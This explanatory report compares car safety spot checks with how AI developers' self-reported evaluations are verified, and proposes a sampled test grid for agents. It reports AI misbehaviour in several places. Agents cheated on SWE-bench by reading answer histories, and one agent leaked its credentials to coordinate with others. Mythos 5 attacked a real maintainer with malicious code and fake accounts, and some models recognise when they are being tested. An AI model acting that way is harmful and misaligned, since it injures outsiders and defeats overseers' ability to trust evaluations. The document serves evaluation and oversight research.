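| Euro NCAP, head impacts | A colour for every ordinary grid point | Euro NCAP, at random | 10 per car, or up to 20 if the manufacturer pays | Lower score for the whole grid; investigation if the factor is outside 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Euro NCAP, emergency braking | A colour for every cell | Euro NCAP, at random | Up to 129 track checks per car | Part or all of the claim for that range of the scenario |
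| NHTSA, driver assistance | That the system passes every required test | NHTSA, at random | About 16 models a year, in the years GAO examined | The checkmark |
| NHTSA, pedestrian protection | A result for every impact point | NHTSA | 10 head points on each selected model, plus leg tests | The credit, if the corrected total is below 60% |
| IIHS, manufacturer tests | The full record of a crash or braking test | IIHS reviews every submission | No repeat tests in the 2024 policy | Not specified in the 2024 policy |
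| EPA, fuel economy | Fuel consumption from laboratory tests | EPA, partly at random and partly for cause | About 15% to 20% of tests | A corrected label; heavy penalties in serious cases |
| Japanese vehicle approval | Results of the legally required tests | The authority witnesses some tests | Varies by test | Loss of approval and a halt to shipments |

Random and targeted checks serve different purposes, and a programme needs to keep their results separate. NHTSA's failure rate of one in eight is useful because it should also apply, roughly, to models that nobody tested. If NHTSA had picked the 16 most doubtful models each year, it would probably have caught more bad claims, but the failure rate would have been a poor guide to the other models. EPA's mixture of the two seems better. Its random checks measure how common the problem is and mean that any car could be inspected, while its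 targeted checks follow up complaints or odd results.

Euro NCAP selects the grid cells it checks almost entirely at random. It could keep using those random checks for the score and add a few that it chooses itself, for instance in a cell where a car does far better than expected from the neighbouring cells. A failed targeted check would have to count only against that cell. Otherwise, two equally accurate manufacturers could lose different numbers of points because a staff member was suspicious of one of them.

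Neither kind of check would probably have uncovered most of what Daihatsu did. An employee could see that a report described a test that hadn't taken place, but a laboratory examining a finished car could not. The conduct went back more than 30 years, and it took a whistleblower to start an investigation. That is a poor record for internal reporting, and it suggests that rating programmes should give manufacturers' engineers a confidential way to contact the programmes directly. This would cost very little compared with a crash test.

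## Self-reported results and spot checks in AI testing today

AI developers publish most of the test results for their own models, usually in a launch post or a system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities, risks and tests. The developer chooses the tests, the number of attempts and which results to publish, so a missing score may mean a bad result or no test at all. A carmaker also supplies predictions for its own cars, but it fills in a grid that somebody else designed and gets no points for the cells it can't claim.

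### What agent developers publish

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. The newest edition of the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of such products, covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, searched public documents for 45 items of information about each:

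| What the public can find | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |

Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, the three agents with documented outside testing, come from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The remaining four agents presumably fall between documented outside testing and none. HubSpot, for example, names a firm that tried to break into its system but doesn't describe the method or results.

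These figures measure disclosure, and some developers have surely run tests they didn't publish. But Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments. The researchers also counted only information about the agent, not about the model inside it. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which have their own system cards.

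A model's system card is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Developers who build agents on other companies' models publish the least. Two-thirds of the safety items are blank for agents sold to businesses, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

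### MLPerf's audits of speed claims

The closest thing in AI to the random checks on carmakers' results is in hardware testing. MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Its organiser, the industry consortium MLCommons, aims to publish new results for running models about every six months, according to its *MLPerf Inference*. Chip and server makers test their own systems and submit the speeds, such as requests handled per second, along with their code and logs. The systems must also reach a set accuracy, so makers can't gain speed by letting accuracy fall below that level.

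A committee reviews MLPerf entries before publication. Under the submission rules, it includes a representative of every company that submitted results, and each company has at most one vote. Competitors therefore examine each other's entries. They know the tricks used to improve results and, unlike Euro NCAP's laboratories, have a commercial reason to object. But they may also prefer to avoid a dispute that could spread to their own entries.

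The inference rules of recent rounds allow up to two audits per round. One entry is drawn at random, and the committee may pick another. The draw selects a company first, then one of its systems. Only systems that customers can obtain are eligible, and only in the division where everyone runs the same models. A system equivalent to one audited in the previous round is exempt.

The committee appoints an auditor with no conflict of interest. Under MLPerf's audit guidelines, the auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and connects to the system remotely. If a direct connection isn't possible, the company shares its screen and types the commands the auditor dictates. The audit takes between four hours and several days. It costs little compared with a crash test, but the company keeps control of the machine throughout.

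A company has little to fear from one random audit in any single round. If 25 companies take part, each has a 4% chance of being picked for it, and a 34% chance of being picked at least once over ten rounds, or about five years. Because the draw picks a company and then one of its systems, a company with ten systems, one of them with a false result, has only a 0.4% chance per round that the false result is checked. A false entry is therefore much less likely to be caught at a company with many entries than at a company with one.

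A company that fails an audit can lose its published result. MLPerf has no correction factor that would lower the company's other results, and the private consortium that runs it can't fine anyone. The main deterrent is probably embarrassment in front of competitors and customers, who use the results to choose hardware worth millions.

### Reruns on a coding leaderboard

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real faults in open-source software. The agent receives a description of the fault and the code, and writes a change. Automated tests then show whether the change works. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks. ("Verified" here means that people checked the tasks, not the entries.)

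A team that wants a place on the leaderboard runs its own agent and submits the code changes for every task, the test logs and a record of the agent's steps. The benchmark's maintainers can easily rerun the tests on the submitted code, but they can't tell from the code whether the agent wrote it unaided and on the first attempt.

SWE-bench has offered an optional check of self-reported results. A team gives the maintainers access to its agent, and they run it on a random subset of the tasks. If they can reproduce the results, the entry gets a mark on the leaderboard. The method is very close to Euro NCAP's, since in both the claims are complete before the organiser draws the sample. But teams have to request the check, so one that doubts its own numbers can avoid it. An entry that fails doesn't get the mark, and the procedure sets no further penalty.

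A small rerun also provides only weak evidence that a team invented results. Suppose a team claims its agent solved 350 of the 500 tasks, but invented 25 of those successes, and the maintainers rerun 50 tasks. About 35 of those will be claimed successes, including two or three invented ones. Agents are less repeatable than cars, so suppose this one repeats a real success nine times out of ten. The maintainers would then see about six failures among the 35, while an honest entry would produce three or four. That difference is too small to justify removing a team from the list.

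Rerunning a test also does not fix a flaw in the test itself. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that some agents had found the official fixes in the project's version history, which was accessible in the test environment. The maintainers closed this loophole and thought it had affected few runs. An agent that looks up the answer will often do so again in a rerun, so the second result matches the first. Similarly, Hyundai's mileage figures passed repeat tests when the government's laboratory used the company's own road data.

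### Retesting on tasks that are not public

The ARC Prize Foundation avoids this problem by withholding some tasks. Its ARC-AGI benchmarks began as puzzles with coloured grids, where the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Some tasks are public, so developers can practise and report scores on them. For its verified leaderboard, the foundation runs the system itself on a "semi-private" set. This set is only semi-private because the foundation has to send the tasks to a commercial model's servers, and they could leak from there. The foundation uses a separate, fully private set for its prize competition, where programs run without internet access.

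The foundation runs the whole hidden set, which works as a sample of all the puzzles it might have written, so it doesn't need a random draw. If a developer's public claim turns out too high, the leaderboard shows the lower score, and the developer faces no other penalty.

In 2025, for example, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence reported that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a very small system, scored about 40% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The foundation measured 32% on 100 semi-private tasks. That is 0.8 times the reported score, a ratio that would trigger an investigation on Euro NCAP's head-impact grid, but it isn't good evidence of exaggeration. A system with a true rate of 40% would score 32% or less on 100 tasks about 6% of the time, and the semi-private tasks may be harder. An early version of OpenAI's o3 model, which the foundation tested in December 2024, scored 82.8%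 on the public tasks and 75.7% on the semi-private ones.

A larger gap appeared on FrontierMath, a set of difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved over 25% of them. When Epoch tested the version that OpenAI released the following April, it solved about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better surrounding software or a different selection of problems. The released model also wasn't the one from December, so OpenAI's claim may well have been true of a model that customers couldn't buy.

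In April 2025, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released came 32nd. Car safety programmes guard against this kind of substitution by choosing their test cars from series production. AI testing has no settled equivalent, although a developer could easily publish a digital fingerprint of the model it tested.

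### From outside tests to resident evaluators

Safety results have had fewer checks of this kind than speed or puzzle scores. Developers have instead invited outside organisations to run their own tests, on terms that gave the developers a lot of control. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI offered all its assessors payment that did not depend on their findings, and some declined it.

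Some of those assessors reviewed OpenAI's work without repeating it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible to see how much harm a criminal could do. Few outside groups have the equipment for this, so OpenAI showed the assessors its methods and results over several weeks and changed the procedure after their comments. Such a review can expose a badly designed test, but it gives little protection against false results if the developer supplies all of them.

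Outside evaluators also had little time. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the longest continuous access that OpenAI gave an outside evaluator before release was two to three weeks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the developer may have used the model internally for a long time. Tests of the model alone also show little about how well the company monitors it, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

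In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a month-long assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving resident evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise.

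### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work on these terms. EconoTimes reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories.

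The first results came in November. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data and took no payment apart from free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

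METR also checked a report that Anthropic had already published, which is closer to what a rating programme does. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two and that the company called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures.

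A Euro NCAP-style spot check would have passed this claim, because 1.97 is less than 2. But the wording gave readers little idea of how close to 2 the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Making that assessment required access to the private document.

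Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Euro NCAP also keeps manufacturers' files confidential, but its laboratories produce some measurements that don't depend on those files.

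*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR discloses these ties. The experiment in Gujarat gives the objection some support, because pollution auditors there reported falsely when the plants chose and paid them. METR takes no money from Anthropic, which removes one of these incentives. But Anthropic did choose METR, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

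### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November 2026, with narrower terms. Each of the four organisations has its own subject:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, they are investigating whether models try to undermine the training and controls meant to keep them, or their successors, in line.
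- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reviews OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, mainly helps OpenAI's researchers to monitor and correct training.

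Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI had to approve, get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and many records from earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report. Transluce says the access isn't "employee-like".

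Apollo's staff can publish what they learn in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with employees who aren't on an approved list, and that no assessor can read employees' internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

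These limits matter because talking to staff is the main advantage of working on site. As at Daihatsu, an employee may know of a false report that no outside test would reveal. At OpenAI, an employee who isn't on the approved list can't discuss a false report with Apollo in any depth without the company's knowledge.

None of these evaluators appears to repeat a random sample of the developer's published tests, and no score falls by a set amount if they find a discrepancy. They choose what to examine, which suits a claim such as "no model has tried to evade its controls" because a single counterexample refutes it. This approach is less useful for a system card with two hundred scores. If METR finds a problem in one area, readers can't infer how many of the other scores could be reproduced.

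OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is ordinary good practice for security holes, but it would remove most of the penalty for a wrong score, since the developer could correct the number before anyone outside had seen the mistake.

### What the law asks for

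The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document attempts to make them misbehave. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta chose not to.

Under the code's safety chapter, signatories are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search for a suitable evaluator, such as a public call open for 20 working days, found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The code contains no instruction for evaluators to repeat a random share of the developer's tests.

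The AI Act also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Under the Act as adopted, developers of general-purpose models can be fined from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office could therefore run something like Euro NCAP's checks without a new law, if it had the staff.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires less. A large developer must publish its approach to catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties to assess that risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must report to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but it may lawfully report that none were. An earlier California bill would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

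The California law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. Hyundai and Kia paid $100 million for mileage figures that were about 4% too high.

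## Whether the scheme could scale to AI agents

Applying Euro NCAP's method to AI agents would require someone other than the developer to draw up a grid of situations. The example below uses invented numbers because none of the AI schemes described so far combines such a grid with developers' predictions, a random draw by an outside body and a fixed penalty.

### A grid with 600 cells

Suppose a programme rates office agents, which read email, edit files and buy things for a company. Its grid has four dimensions:

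- ten kinds of task, such as booking travel or fixing a fault in software
- four sets of tools, from read-only access to full use of a company card
- three settings for other agents: none, a cooperative one, and one that gives bad advice
- five disturbances: none, a broken tool, a missing file, an ambiguous request, and an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page

That makes 10 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 600 cells. A run fails if the agent doesn't finish the task or does something it had no permission to do. (A real programme should score the two separately, since an agent that gives up is a nuisance and one that empties the company account is a disaster.) The developer predicts a failure rate for each cell:

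| Colour | Failure rate | Points | Cells claimed | Failures in 300 runs that overturn the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 1% | 1.00 | 300 | 7 or more |
| Yellow | above 1%, up to 5% | 0.75 | 180 | 23 or more |
| Orange | above 5%, up to 20% | 0.50 | 60 | 74 or more |
| Red | above 20% | 0.00 | 60 | not in the draw |

The claim scores 465 of 600 points, or 77.5%. From the 540 cells that earn points, the outside body draws 33 green, 20 yellow and 7 orange, in proportion to the number of cells of each colour. It runs the agent 300 times in each of these 60 cells, for a total of 18,000 runs.

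Suppose 53 of the 60 predictions hold. Five cells predicted green turn out yellow, and one predicted yellow turns out orange. One more cell predicted green turns out red because the agent obeys the hidden instruction in 80 of 300 runs. The 60 cells earn 49 points instead of the 51.5 the developer predicted. The correction factor is therefore 49/51.5, or 0.951, which lowers the rating from 77.5% to 73.7%.

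### What a pass means when results are random

A car that stops in time at 40 km/h will usually do so again, so one run is enough to check most cells. A single run shows very little about an agent, because one that fails a fifth of the time will still pass 80% of the time. The developer's prediction is therefore about how often the agent passes, and a check can support it only with some degree of confidence.

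Under the detection formula used for cars, about 300 independent runs without a failure are enough to claim with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is at most 1%. Claiming a rate of at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs, and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

Requiring 300 runs without a failure is hard on honest developers. An agent that fails 1% of the time, as claimed, would pass the check only 5% of the time. One that fails 0.5% of the time would pass 22% of the time, and even one that fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the claimed rate, would fail the check about one time in four.

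The limits in the table give the developer the benefit of the doubt instead. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has seven or more failures in 300 runs, and so fails the check, only about 3% of the time. But an agent with a true rate of 2% passes more often than not, and the check catches one with a true rate of 3% about 80% of the time. A programme has to choose who gets the benefit of the doubt, and it would make sense to favour the developer for clumsy travel bookings and the public for deleted medical records.

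The programme also has to decide whether to use 300 runs on one cell or spread them over 300 random draws from the green cells. Spreading them supports a claim about average performance across those cells, but an agent that fails every time in two of the 300 green cells would still have a 13% chance of passing every run.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of agents with internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent publicly leaked its own account details so that other agents running the same test could use them, and later left written instructions for coordinating. Isolating the runs should prevent this, but a programme that runs thousands at once has to make sure the isolation works.

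Someone, or more likely another model, must also judge whether each run failed. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of good runs as failures, a flawless agent will be marked as failing about three runs in 300. People can reread the flagged runs, but they won't see the failures the grader missed. Graders are least reliable on questions of judgement. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's ethics scores for 74 business proposals with human ratings and found a rank correlation of only 0.57.

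### Cheap runs and better evidence

The main argument for scaling is that software tests cost little. At a dollar a run, the example above would cost $18,000, though testing an agent that works for hours on each task would cost far more. Tests can also run in parallel and, unlike crash tests, don't destroy a car. Drawing 60 cells instead of three or five gives a 95% chance of including at least one false claim if a developer has exaggerated in 5% of cells, and a 99.8% chance if it has exaggerated in 10%.

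Testers can also restart an agent from the same moment as often as they like. In AISI's July tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary of the agent's work from just before the attack, edited it, and let the model continue in simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 went on attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. No crash laboratory can rewind a car to half a second before the impact and change one thing. (Twenty-five runs are few, though, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

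Euro NCAP is more lenient with claims backed by simulation than with claims that aren't, and an agent programme could do the same. A developer that uploads complete records of its own runs before the random draw could keep the share of its claim that survives checking, while one that sends only numbers could lose the whole claim after a second failure. An agent's answers to questions should count as weak evidence of how it will act. Järviniemi and colleagues asked seven models directly whether continuing the attack would harm real people, and six of them often attacked in situations where they had said it would cause such harm. A developer that fills in its grid from question-and-answer tests could therefore sincerely submit results that badly misstate how its agent acts.

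### Proposals that borrow from cars and other industries

Several people have proposed ratings like those for cars. The University of York's *Automatic Testing Mechanism (ATM)* describes a project that automatically computed an NCAP-like rating for robots and autonomous systems, because the public needs a simple indicator of their safety. Hajdari (2026) reports that a US nonprofit has founded an institute for children's AI safety with an approach "modelled on independent crash-test ratings", so that parents can check an AI product as they would check a car. Hajdari notes that the institute hasn't yet explained what a crash test for a chatbot would be (quoted in Gruber, 2026), which is the difficult part.

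In the most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outside auditors with access to confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. They argue that publishing more information can't be enough, because many details are rightly secret and need experts to interpret them. They also argue that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries, and they blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters on too much self-certification.

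They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception. They recommend the lowest level now for all frontier developers and the second soon for the leading ones. They consider the top two not yet feasible. The levels resemble Euro NCAP's distinction between self-claims and simulation, except that they indicate how far to trust a result and don't change a score.

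The proposal's eight design principles do not include a random draw. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures instead of checking only what the company has selected. A grid designed by the outside body would partly achieve this, because a developer would get no points for a cell it left blank. The two methods could also be combined, with random checks for the hundreds of routine claims and auditors' judgement for the rest.

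### No agreed grid

Vehicle tests can be ordered by speed, so a test at 45 km/h falls between those at 40 and 50. Agent tasks have no such order, and an agent that books flights well may still book hotels badly. There is also no agreement on which tasks belong in the grid or how many points each should be worth.

The first problem affects random sampling less than one might expect. Sampling requires a complete list of cells, but neighbouring cells don't have to resemble each other. A random draw from 600 cells supports a conclusion about all 600, whatever order they are listed in.

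Records of past harm can help to fill the list, as German crash records did for pedestrian tests. Shen and colleagues built ten scenarios from the largest recent enforcement actions of ten US federal agencies, including one about a lender's discriminatory loans. Brundage and colleagues compared their four risk categories, which include misuse and unintended behaviour, with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI or did little harm. Four categories are far fewer than 600 cells, and old incidents are a poor guide to what new models can do. But the first American car ratings used a single kind of crash, so an agent programme could also start with one type of product.

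The grid would also have to specify which configuration of the product to test. AISI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. That is sensible for studying a model, but it would give the wrong failure rate for the agent that customers buy.

### Weekly updates

A developer can change an agent's model, tools or instructions in any week. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. How much an update can matter is clear from AISI's simulations of 100 security exercises, in which Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

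| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. It rose among OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. A buyer who relied on an earlier version's rating could have overestimated or underestimated the rate for a newer one.

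Brundage and colleagues suggest that findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A rating could apply to only one version, identified by a digital fingerprint. After a small update, the developer could claim that no cell had become worse, and the outside body could check this by spreading 300 runs over random cells. That would catch a rise in the average failure rate from 1% to 3% about four times out of five. Large updates would need a new draw. This is much more work than rating a car once, but affordable at software prices. Frequent updates seem to raise the cost of the method without undermining it.

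### Test cells as training material

An outside body that tests an agent on the developer's servers has to send it the tasks, and the developer can keep them. An agent trained on those tasks may have only memorised the answers. By contrast, if Euro NCAP draws a cell at 40 km/h and the manufacturer then improves the car at that speed, buyers get a better car.

A programme can solve this by publishing the cell but writing new content for it each time. The developer would know that one cell combines travel booking, a company card and a hidden instruction, but not which journey or which instruction. AISI produced its 100 scenarios with an automated pipeline, so producing new ones needn't take much work. A programme should use many different cases per cell anyway, because 300 runs of one case only show how the agent handles that case.

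Developers could still train an agent on thousands of similar cases. If the agent then handles new ones, it has really improved, at least on cases of that kind. The remaining danger is that automatically written cases share a style the agent learns to recognise.

### Rare but severe failures

Some failures are too rare to detect with any affordable sample. An outside body would need about three million runs without a severe failure to support a claim that such failures occur at most once in a million runs.

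Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) indicates how large a search for serious failures can be. An earlier scan of about 141,000 records of security tests had found three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems, but it missed some records, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further case as serious. A random sample of a few thousand would almost certainly have contained none of the four cases. Four in 481 million isn't a failure rate, though, because most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to break in.

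Testers can look for failures where they are likely. AISI started each simulated exercise with a record of failed attempts, which may tempt an agent to try something improper. This finds weaknesses quickly, as the old search for the worst spots on a bonnet did, but it doesn't measure how often they matter in ordinary use. Some severe failures are also common enough to show up in a small random sample. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, so even ten runs chosen at random would probably have included one of those nine.

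For the rarest cases, reporting is more promising than sampling. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes draft guidelines for incident reports, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. A company would have to report an incident even if the agent had believed it was in a simulation. These reports would reveal failures nobody had thought to include in the test grid, but only after they had happened.

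### Models that recognise a test

A spot check compares the developer's test results with someone else's. If a model behaves well in both sets of tests because it detects that it is being tested, the results will agree but the rating will be wrong. Until 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the laboratory emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then, so repeating the test in a laboratory couldn't expose the fault. Volkswagen did this on purpose, and a large enough penalty might have deterred it, but a model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

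Models can already tell tests from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions about where each came from. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did best. This work extends a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, who measured up to 95% for agent sessions.

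These figures show what models can do when asked, not whether they do it unprompted during a task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a 2026 study, examined the internal activity of six models. In every model, a simple statistical classifier could use that activity to separate test prompts from real ones. This doesn't prove that the models change their behaviour either, but it means that a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

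The best evidence on behaviour comes from the follow-up to the July incident, which AISI (2026) summarised in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of the simulated exercises. Later Anthropic models attacked far less, but they suspected such a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall in the attack rate, from 60% to almost nothing, is real improvement.

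Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, so its 32% attack rate may be too high for real conditions. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in a replica of an earlier incident only after correctly stating that it was simulated. This is a weak excuse, because in July Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation.

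A programme could measure how easily models recognise each cell as a test, as Li and colleagues do for whole benchmarks, and replace the obvious ones. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also suppress the activity linked to awareness of being tested and see whether behaviour changes. Both methods would reduce the problem, but newer models may recognise the improved tests too.

It may be better to draw the sample from real use. A developer could publish a forecast, for instance that at most one session in 1,000 includes an unauthorised action, and an outside body could later check it by examining 3,000 random sessions. OpenAI already does the forecasting part. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. The model couldn't recognise the test, because the outside body would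 choose the sessions only after they had ended. Euro NCAP did something similar when it replaced a short test route for speed limit recognition with 2,000 km of ordinary roads. Customers' privacy and the developer's control of the records are obstacles, and any harm would have happened before the check.

### Groups of agents

In the grid so far, other agents are part of the surroundings. But agents from many developers may also work together, and there are 2,118,760 ways to choose 5 products from 50. That count leaves out different versions, different roles and teams with several copies of one product. At 300 runs per combination, testing every combination would take about 636 million runs.

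An outside body wouldn't need to test many of the combinations. If it drew 300 at random, ran each once and saw no failure, it could be 95% confident that the average failure rate across all combinations was below 1%, however many there were. Up to 1% of them, about 21,000, could still fail every time, so it would be wise to draw the most widely used ones more often. But the method starts with a prediction for each combination, and no developer can predict how its agent will behave with 49 products that it doesn't control.

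There are good reasons to doubt that groups of agents behave like their members, so predictions for single agents may not be an adequate substitute for predictions about groups. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents in which each agent is safe on every input but the combined system is unsafe. This proves that unsafe pairs exist, but not that they are common.

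Shen and colleagues gave 12 tasks with a conflict between profit and ethics to single agents and to teams built from the same model. In the ten consulting tasks, team members had roles such as research director or web-search intern and exchanged emails. With Anthropic's Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals than single agents but worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the teams' proposals 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' 0.72. Only about a fifth of the gap in the automatic scores came from single agents refusing the job. Team members with narrow tasks ignored ethics, and colleagues stopped emailing members who raised concerns.

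With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and nearly closed in a task on treating sepsis. It stayed at 0.14 in a news recommendation task. The two OpenAI models in the study showed no general gap. In consulting, single agents scored about the same with either Opus model while teams improved greatly, so a test of single agents would have missed the change.

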